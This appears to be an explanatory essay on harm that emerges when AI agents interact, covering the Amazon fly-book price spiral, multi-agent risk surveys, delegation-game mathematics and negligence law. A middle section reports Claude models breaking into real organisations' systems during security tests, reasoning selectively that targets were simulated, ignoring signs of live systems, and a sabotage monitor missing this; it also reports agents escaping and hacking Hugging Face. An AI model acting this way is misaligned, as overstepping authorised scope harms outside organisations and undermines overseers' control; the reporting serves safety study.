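# Unforeseen Harm from Interacting AI Systems: Whether It Is a Distinct Safety Risk

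## What the claim says, with an early example

AI systems that each pursue a limited goal can together cause harm that none of them aimed at and none of their operators foresaw. Researchers have studied such harm under several names, including emergent misbehaviour and multi-agent risk. Examples have occurred in online shops, stock markets and, more recently, groups of language models. One of the earliest and best documented involved two very simple programs that set prices for a book about flies.

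In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) recounts that Eisen first took this for a joke. The next day both new copies were priced near $2.8 million, and he kept watching until he found the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, presumably because somebody had noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

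Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. After *n* rounds, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. Nobody recorded where the climb began. If bordeebook started from an ordinary $134.97, the number of rounds to the peak is ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 134.97) ÷ ln(1.2684), or about 51, which would take about seven weeks at one round a day. The formula fits the later prices closely, as the rise from bordeebook's price on the day of the discovery, about $2.2 million, to the peak corresponds to almost exactly ten rounds.

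The price would have kept climbing even with a markup far below 27%. When a rival always undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% makes the product of the two factors greater than 1, so the price rises without limit. A 1% markup would have brought the book to the same peak price in about four years.

Neither program malfunctioned. profnath's rule kept its copy the cheapest by a small margin. bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more should sell nothing. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, then resell it at a profit. Either rule makes sense if the other seller's price is fixed. Against a fixed price of $100, profnath would have listed at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06, and neither would have moved again. But neither rule accounted for the chance that the other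 seller's price would change in response.

The general claim is that the same thing can happen among far more capable systems, with more at stake. Each system does what its builders made it to do, but the combination causes harm. How worried one should be, and what would help, depends on whether the harm would disappear if every system predicted the others perfectly, or whether some would remain because of the systems' incentives or the rules they act under. For the fly book, perfect prediction would almost certainly have been enough if the programs could have acted on it, since neither seller gained anything from a price no one would pay. But as Eisen noted, neither algorithm had a built-in "sanity check" on its prices. A program that could only multiply would have gone on multiplying even if it had forecast the spiral.

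### Agents, principals and narrow goals

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with some autonomy. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey of the field, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but they acknowledge the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The Amazon programs are agents only in the weakest sense. They changed prices without asking anyone, but the goal was the seller's, and each program only applied a multiplier.

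Agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Robots in an automated warehouse are designed as such a system. The two sellers' pricing tools became one when both sellers listed the same book, though probably neither seller thought of them that way.

A narrow goal is an objective that leaves out most of what the agent's actions affect, including the effects on other agents. "Be slightly cheaper than the next seller" is a narrow goal, and every goal that anyone can write down is narrow to some degree. Narrowness is different from misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an agent pursues and what its principal wants. An agent can pursue exactly what its principal wants and still do damage, because the principal's wishes may be narrow too. The Amazon programs arguably had both faults, since neither program's rule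 accounted for the other's, and the result was a $23 million asking price for a textbook, which no bookseller would want.

### Three predictions an agent can get wrong

A failure to anticipate means acting on a wrong or missing prediction. When other agents are present, there are at least three things to predict, and predicting one correctly does not guarantee predicting the others correctly.

An agent can be wrong about what other agents will do. For example, a self-driving car trained where traffic keeps right might share a road with one trained where traffic keeps left. Both drive well, and each is wrong only about which side the other will take.

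A system can also be wrong about how the others will react to it. Whenever profnath's program ran, it apparently had bordeebook's current price to the cent, but it did not account for how its own new price would lead bordeebook to raise its price by 27%.

It can also be wrong about the combined effect of everyone's actions, even if no one reacts to what anyone else does. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of overfishing across several regions. Each group catches the local fish, which it can see, until the total catch passes a threshold and the whole population collapses. A group could know its own waters and its nearest neighbour's perfectly and still not know the total catch, which also depends on groups it knows nothing about.

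Manheim uses poker to show that such prediction is limited partly by the number of possible situations. By his count, Texas Hold'em without betting has about 2.8 trillion possible situations with two players and 3.3 quadrillion with three, and each further player multiplies the number by a similar factor of more than a thousand. Betting makes prediction harder still. A bet reveals something about a player's hidden cards, and players who know this sometimes bet to mislead, so each player has to model the others' decisions. Poker also has fixed rules, which most markets and networks lack. But when Manheim wrote, programs were already beating the best humans at the two-player no-limit game, though they were far from fully solving it. An agent can do well without predicting everything, and a pricing program did not need to predict much.

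### From faulty software to agents with interests

The idea is older than today's agents. In 2006 the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, wrote about complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from that of their components. He expected more unwanted behaviour of this kind as software became more complex, interconnected and widespread, and he asked for research into tools to anticipate, detect and diagnose it. His evidence was a collection of cases, including London's Millennium Footbridge, where walkers and the swaying deck reinforced each other's movement, and a fault in Ethernet networks by which a computer that has just won the use of a shared cable tends to keep winning it.

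Some students at Brown University who reviewed the paper three years later were not convinced. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, accepted that ants and drivers act without seeing the whole, but pointed out that software has an author who generally does see it. Gomez asked how failing to predict what a system will do is different from writing a buggy system. Another student, James Tavares, reacted similarly to Mogul's examples, which he saw as bad design with bugs that someone should fix.

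This is a good objection for software with a single author, but it is much weaker when the parts have different owners. Neither Amazon seller wrote the other's rule, and no one designed the combination. Either seller could have worked out the other's multiplier by watching the page for a few days, as Eisen did, but it was no one's job to do so.

Even a single team that checks its parts carefully can miss a problem, as John Rushby showed in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk from the research institute SRI International. Suppose engineers verify that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. Neither proof rules out the possibility that C, perhaps by breaking down, will disrupt the interaction between A and B, even while A and B work correctly. Rushby gives this as the reason why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft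 and engines. He suspected that the word "emergence" was "more glitter than substance". He thought the causes were all forms of ignorance, whether of the requirements that will turn out to matter, of everything the components can do, or of the ways they interact. If so, perfect prediction would be enough to prevent the harm.

Manheim reached a similar diagnosis for systems that learn and optimise. He starts from a known problem with single systems, in which a designer gives the system a measurable stand-in for the real goal and the system pushes that measure to an extreme where it no longer matches the goal. Several agents acting together can reach that extreme even when none of them would have done so alone, which Manheim calls accidental steering. His four other types of failure are coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, and three in which an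 opponent exploits an agent's blind spots, feeds it false or filtered data, or takes control of the system it runs on. His definition of a multi-agent failure covers cases with and without malice.

Manheim traces all five to models that do not fully account for other agents, sometimes because they treat the others' behaviour as noise. He argues that since every model simplifies, the conditions for failure are always present where enough uncoordinated agents interact. He cites the fly book as proof that runaway dynamics do not need complexity. One weakness of his definition is that it counts only harm to an agent's own results, so it excludes harm to a customer who overpays because two pricing programs have stopped competing.

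Later work returned to Mogul's vocabulary. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann and colleagues, 2024) treats emergence as a safety problem and concentrates on systems with many kinds of feedback, where the behaviour of the whole does not follow from the agents' individual policies alone. It may still follow from those policies combined. Neither Amazon multiplier is enough to predict the spiral, but the two together predict it very well, so the spiral was emergent only in the sense that nobody had multiplied them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sorts cases by a scale of emergence, from simple faults in technical systems to entirely new systems at several levels.

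### Three ways to fail, and what makes them likelier

The 2025 survey by Hammond and 43 colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation also considers the agents' incentives. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win don't qualify. People seldom share goals that completely, but a company that puts several agents on one job can easily give them identical goals.

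Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but partly overlap end up worse off than they needed to be. More exactly, Hammond and colleagues count any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. This includes wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared resource. In one of their small-scale examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

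In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete or act independently, and this harms others. In the usual case, sellers work together to keep prices high. The survey notes that it may be hard to attribute any intent to collude to simple trading programs.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that greater capability may make the outcomes of conflict and collusion worse, because those failures stem from the agents' objectives. Even if each restaurant assistant could foresee exactly what all the others would do, its best move would still be to book everything, since holding back on its own would only lose its user a table. The ignorance Rushby describes and the imperfect models Manheim describes do not explain this kind of failure.

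The survey also names seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to these failures largely regardless of what the agents want:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
- network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections change how the whole group behaves;
- selection pressures, where training, or the choices of developers and users, favour undesirable behaviour;
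- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to each other fall into feedback loops, cycles in which each one's output changes the input to which the others respond;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that are hard to call off;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings for attack that such systems create.

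According to the survey, the list is not exhaustive and its items overlap. The survey also qualifies the three failure modes, noting that many risks come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" rather than from agents competently pursuing their objectives. It covers those under the risk factors.

The Amazon programs are a case of incompetence. The survey mentions them in two footnotes, once beside its discussion of collusion in markets and once as a simpler case similar to the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading programs took part in a feedback loop. "Feedback loop" describes the case better than "collusion", because colluding sellers profit from a high price and these two had set their prices too high to sell anything. Taken literally, the survey's definition also makes the case a conflict, since both sellers would have been better off at around $100. The restaurant bookings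 are a conflict too, if enough assistants make them. The definition depends on outcomes, so it covers both failures that a few days of watching would have prevented and failures that would remain even with perfect foresight.

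## How unforeseen harm differs from malice

An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, then cancels all but one, costs the restaurants the same money whether or not it meant to. But what would stop it depends largely on why it does this. Four versions of the assistant could make the same bookings for different reasons.

A blind assistant cannot foresee the harm because it can only check which tables are free. It cannot find out that a thousand other assistants are also booking, or that a table cancelled at seven o'clock stays empty all evening.

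A careless assistant could learn the cost of late cancellations from a notice on every restaurant's booking page, but it never opens the notice because its task does not require it to.

An indifferent assistant has read the notice and correctly predicts that tables will sit empty. It makes the bookings anyway because its goal is to get its user dinner, and it gives no weight to the restaurants' losses.

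An assistant working for a restaurant would be malicious if it booked another restaurant's tables to keep them empty. It would also be malicious if it were told to make its own restaurant the only busy one in town and knew that this meant emptying the others.

Suppose each assistant received a perfect forecast of what its bookings would do. The malicious one would use it to do harm more effectively. The indifferent one would carry on as before, although a cancellation fee might stop it. The blind and careless ones might hold back, but only if their goals include some concern for the restaurants. If not, they would carry on knowingly, as the indifferent one does. Ignorance can therefore hide indifference, and it is hard to tell which is to blame until the agent gets the missing information. This complication did not arise with the fly book because the absurd prices did not benefit even the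 sellers.

Recklessness, which falls between carelessness and indifference, means going ahead despite a known risk. A reckless assistant has seen signs that the restaurants may lose money but neither looks into them nor stops. Misalignment is a mismatch between an agent and its principal, so it can accompany any of the four. The indifferent assistant is misaligned if its user cares about the restaurants and well aligned if not, while the rival's saboteur is fully aligned with its principal.

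None of this requires software to have feelings or awareness. An agent foresees a harm if it has predicted that harm somewhere in its working. To test whether the prediction affects what the agent does, researchers can then change the information and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Much discussion of AI risk has used a coarser division between accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, defines accident risks as those from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as those from people who use AI systems for malicious purposes. The rival's saboteur is a clear case of misuse, and the blind assistant has caused an accident. The indifferent assistant fits neither category well, since it works as intended and nobody wishes the restaurants any harm.

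Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third heading, structure, for how a technology changes the situation in which people act. A technology may create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and it may make a competition seem winner-take-all. The article's summary from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives the example of AI potentially destabilising nuclear deterrence. If AI seemed to make a country's hidden missiles easier to find, that country might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, even if every system worked and nobody wanted a war.

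The restaurant bookings have a structure of this sort too, because a developer whose assistant held back would lose customers to the others.

The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the split between accident and misuse because negligence does not clearly fit either category. Another researcher understood him to think that a substantial part of the risk of an existential catastrophe, maybe most of it, came from events that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. If a company releases a system despite knowing about a dangerous side effect, "accident" seems the wrong word for the resulting harm.

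This is partly a dispute about words. People call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The word "structural" arguably does more to excuse people, since it suggests that the situation was at fault rather than any particular person or company. But Krueger's complaint would still apply if the words changed, because one event can involve several kinds of failure at once. The booking assistant may not have foreseen the harm, its developer may have been careless in not testing it alongside other systems, and more careful developers may be at a disadvantage in the market. It seems better to ask separately what each agent and each company predicted and how much weight it gave to that prediction.

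### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an unusually detailed attempt to answer those questions about real agents. It covered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was not told which systems it was allowed to attack. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

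Each model worked alone, so these were not multi-agent failures, but they show how hard it can be to tell blindness from recklessness, even with a complete record of an agent's actions and written reasoning. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of a simulation. That would make the models roughly blind. By September the company no longer accepted this account and wrote that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

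The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the history, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs likely came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it noted that an obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

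So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but it mostly misread it while it had a task to finish. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. About 200 actions later, it did so in about 15%.

Even correct beliefs might not have stopped the model. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to its action, adding signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. A merely blind or careless agent should have become more cautious, so this result points towards recklessness. But the model abandoned its original route in every replay where the output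 included an unambiguous statement that the system was live and on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated repository to use instead.

The other incidents looked different. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, which a careless agent would not do, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It broke into another organisation's system and stopped once it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because it was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned whether it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, then tried seven more times. The stop command failed, again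 because of a configuration mistake, and the model went on to enter a system that it took for part of the exercise.

Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because it showed biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and tended to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic accepted that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it wants its models to behave well when other safeguards fail. These models had ample evidence that one had failed, so they should have stopped even if the testers had misinformed them.

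The models showed no sign of malice towards the organisations affected. They set out to break into something because that was the exercise, but harming outsiders was not part of their goal. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the actions, evade oversight or pursue any aim beyond the assigned task. The evidence that the models were sincere is weaker. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity detected hints of unstated doubt in 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning mentioned a simulation. Anthropic considered those hints inconclusive. Its findings cover only these four incidents, and it had yet to assess a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in its own testing of Mythos 5.

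### Catching and stopping an agent that means no harm

A search for deception may find nothing when an agent has no plan to deceive. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitoring system meant mainly to catch sabotage. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Reading an agent's reasoning is a sensible way to look for hidden intentions, but here it made the monitor less effective because the monitor repeated the agent's mistake.

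An agent that is not trying to do harm may stop when someone asks. Anthropic replayed moments just before Mythos 5 took harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in none without a reminder. The figure fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

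The right warning depends on what the agent has got wrong. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, and it still interacted with the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut that to about 23%, and most of those interactions were limited to reading pages and data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The research model needed permission to stop. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. When the offer came later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it ended the task only 40% of the time.

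Stopping on request does not prove good intentions, since a malicious agent might also stop for a while to avoid attention. But these results suggest that clear limits and an easy way to give up would have prevented much of the harm. Training can also help, and Anthropic has exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting this. It left early versions of them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because its employees found the model more usable without them, and it now regards that as a mistake. In a simulated version of the break-in tests, where an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Because of that provocation, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

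### Consistent errors and random ones

An agent without malice can still go wrong in the same way every time, or it can go wrong differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these describes the errors of language models. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance. If a user needs a table for ten, an assistant that always books for thirteen has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9. An assistant that books for seven half the time and thirteen the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided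 by total error, which is 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern did not arise only because hard questions take longer.

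In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. An agent acting in the world usually cannot average its attempts this way, because it cannot undo the first one.

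Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested 2025 models on tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, bias (consistent error) could dominate as models improve.

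The break-ins look more systematic than this would predict. Opus 4.7 made its attack in four separate runs of the same test, and each time it mistook the same real company for the fictional target. In 75% of replays of its deliberation, the research model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. So a consistent error can come from a wrong belief that happens to suit the task, not only from a consistent hidden goal. Chance also played a large part. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model recognised a real company and backed off, the model did so again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

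Random errors also limit what anyone can foresee when agents interact. If an assistant books for seven on one attempt and thirteen on the next, another agent can at best know how often each happens. Consistent errors are easier to predict, but averaging over many copies of the same model will not remove them.

### Negligence and foreseeability

Courts deal with unintended harm largely through the law of negligence. Broadly, a person or company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes a kind of harm it should have foreseen. Usually only the general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A person who could not have foreseen the harm is normally not liable for negligence. Recklessness and intent can bring heavier penalties than negligence.

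In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. For example, a company should pay for a $10,000 test that would remove a 5% chance of a $1 million loss, because *P* × *L* is $50,000. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it shows why an unlikely harm can still be worth guarding against.

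Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the legal question is what the people and companies behind it could have foreseen. Even when an agent could not foresee the harm it caused, its developer may well have been careless. California made a similar argument in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

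California also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably", which is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. A company may not know what an erratic agent will do next and still know that an erratic agent with hacking skills is likely to break into something. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair objection to California's choice of defendant, but it is harder to call a problem unforeseeable when the whole industry knows about it.

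Despite the emphasis on foreseeability, California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not negligence. Florida claimed negligence in a separate suit over ChatGPT that it filed against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land (2026). It also claimed strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care.

Some legislators want to make such claims easier. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a developer could not escape liability just by showing that it meant no harm. In Europe, the withdrawal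 of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps, which the European legislator Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. They also discussed the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system.

That difficulty is greater when the harm comes from interacting systems with different owners. Suppose that 1,000 developers each sell a booking assistant, the assistants together cost restaurants $1 million, and a fix would cost each developer $100. Fixing all of them would cost $100,000, a tenth of the loss. But if only one developer pays for the fix, the other 999 assistants take the tables that its assistant leaves free and cancel them just as late. The fix then saves the restaurants almost nothing, so under Hand's formula no developer is negligent for failing to make it alone, even if all of them foresee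 the empty tables exactly. Antitrust law has a similar difficulty with harm that nobody arranged, because it generally requires an agreement between competitors.

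## Why systems that each work well can do badly together

None of those 1,000 developers could have saved the restaurants alone, however well it built its own assistant. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study problems of this kind mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal leaves its decisions to one agent. The agents play a game with one another, and the outcome affects the principals.

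Every outcome of the game has two sets of scores, one for how well it meets each agent's goal and one for how well it suits each principal. Sourbut and colleagues call it a problem of control when a principal does badly because its agent performs poorly or has a goal different from the principal's, and a problem of cooperation when a principal does badly because agents that serve their own principals well interfere with each other.

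### Two cars and two routes

In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for taking the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The first number in each cell below is the first car's score.

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
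|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the other car takes the autobahn, a car scores 3 by also taking it and 2 by taking the beachfront. If the other car takes the beachfront, a car scores 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is better either way, so both cars take it and score 3 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither car can gain by changing just its own choice. If the cars had split up, they would have averaged 4.

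Neither car has made a mistake, and each would still have chosen the autobahn if it had known the other's route in advance. It would be hard to persuade either one to switch, because the car on the beachfront would get only 2 points. They could toss a coin each morning for the autobahn, which would give each an average of 4. But the car that lost the toss would gain a point by taking the autobahn anyway, so something would have to enforce the agreement.

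The first passenger prefers the beachfront, which is worth 4 to them when the other car is elsewhere, while a crowded autobahn is worth only 2. The second passenger gets 6 from an empty autobahn and 3 from a crowded one. When both cars take the autobahn, the passengers average 2.5. If the first car took the beachfront, both passengers would be better off and they would average 5, the best result possible. The passengers' interests barely conflict, so the conflict between the cars arises because the first car's objective doesn't match its passenger's preferences.

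### Four ways to measure what went wrong

Sourbut and colleagues separate these problems with four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Two sets of scores may use different scales, so the calculation first centres each set and divides it by its size. If *d* is the distance between the rescaled scores of agent *i* and its principal, then

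IAᵢ = 1 − ½*d*

Alignment runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The first car's rescaled scores in the four cells of the table, read row by row, are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1. Its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. Using the largest gap between the two sets of scores as the distance keeps the arithmetic simple. That gap is 4/3, in the cell where the first car has the beachfront to itself, so the first car's alignment is ⅓. The second car's is ⅚.

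Individual capability is how well an agent does for itself, given what the others are doing:

ICᵢ = (actual score − worst possible score) ÷ (best possible score − worst possible score)

When the other car is on the autobahn, a car can get between 2 and 3. If it takes the autobahn nine times out of ten, it averages 2.9 and its capability is 0.9.

Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. The calculation compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total score. If *dᵢ* is agent *i*'s distance from that imaginary agent, and *aᵢ* is its share of the total strength of all the agents' preferences, then

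CA = 1 − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*

This equals 1 only when all the agents want the same thing. For the two cars it is ⅓.

Collective capability is how far the agents can get beyond what self-interest alone would produce. Let *B* be the best average score they could achieve, *N* the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *M* the worst average that could result given the size of the agents' individual errors. A group with collective capability CC achieves an average of at least

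*M* + CC × (*B* − *N*)

Two cars that make no errors have *M* = *N* = 3 and *B* = 4. They are sure of 3 if their collective capability is 0, 3.5 if it is 0.5, and 4 if it is 1. The measure does not depend on whether they achieve this through promises, messages, social norms or institutions.

An agent must predict what the others will do to respond well, so accurate prediction is part of individual capability. The ability to make and keep bargains is part of collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so agents that predict each other perfectly may still fail to make or keep a bargain.

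### Poor results without any error

In the route game, good agents lose one point out of a possible four. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total (Lemma 2). Their proof uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players would both gain from restraint but each has a reason to abandon it.

Suppose that two agents can each hold back or grab, and that scores run from 0 to 100. If both hold back, they get 99 each. If only one grabs, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both grab, they get 1 each. Grabbing is better by one point whatever the other agent does, so both grab, and each gets 1 point instead of 99. This happens even though each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and makes the best possible response to the other. With different scores, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to the full 100 points.

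An accurate forecast does not help here, because an agent will grab whether it knows the other will grab or knows the other will hold back. Forecasts could matter if the agents were going to meet again, since an agent might then hold back to avoid retaliation, but that would be a different game, with different consequences for grabbing. One could say that a binding agreement also changes the game, but Sourbut and colleagues count the ability to make one as collective capability, separate from what the agents want.

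Agents can get a bad result like the one in that game even when they want similar things. Lemma 4 shows this with a puzzle called the traveller's dilemma. Two agents each claim a whole number of points from 1 to 99. If the claims are equal, each agent receives what it claimed. If they differ, the agent with the lower claim receives that amount plus 2, and the other receives the lower amount minus 1. The agents' scores therefore never differ by more than 3 points, and both agents much prefer high claims to low ones.

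If both agents claim 99, either can do better by claiming 98, which gets it 100 points. The other agent, foreseeing this, does better with 97. The same reasoning applies at every step down until both claim 1, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 1 point instead of 99. With more possible claims, the agents' preferences become almost identical, yet the loss approaches the whole range of possible payoffs.

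Foresight drives these claims down. Two cruder agents that always claimed 90 would get 90 each, but they would be easy to exploit, since an agent that claimed 89 against one would get 91.

### Heavy losses from tiny errors

Lemma 5 concerns a different kind of harm, in which the agents have no reason to reach a bad outcome. Suppose two agents each choose plan A, B or C. The table shows one agent's score, and the other agent is scored the same way.

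| Own plan | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A is always best, so agents that make no errors both choose it and get 100, the highest score in the game. If both choose B instead, each gets 0.99, when the most it could have got given the other's choice was 1. By the measure above, both agents have a capability of 99%, yet together they have lost more than 99% of the available score. Sourbut and colleagues prove that however small the agents' errors are, there is some game in which errors of that size can make them lose nearly all of the available score.

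This happens because each agent loses almost nothing from its own error, but that error greatly reduces what the other can gain. Someone who reviewed either agent separately, taking the other's behaviour as given, would find very little to correct. Correcting just one of them would be enough to solve the problem, though. Once one agent reliably chooses A, the other can gain 100 points by doing the same, and a 99% capable agent would get at least 99 of those. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, correcting one agent's behaviour only gives the other agent 100 points.

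If every agent predicted the others perfectly, the harm in Lemma 5 would disappear because it comes from prediction error, but the harm in Lemmas 2 and 4 would remain because it comes from the incentives.

In many games, small errors do much less harm. Sourbut and colleagues show that if every outcome slightly imperfect agents might reach lies close to a true equilibrium, the loss from small errors stays in proportion to that distance. In the route game, small errors even help. If each car mistakenly takes the beachfront one time in ten, the average score rises from 3 to 3.15, because the cars meet on the autobahn less often.

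### Adding up the losses

Theorem 1 of the paper combines these sources of harm into an upper limit on what the principals lose compared with their best possible average:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*N* − *M*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *N*)] + *R*

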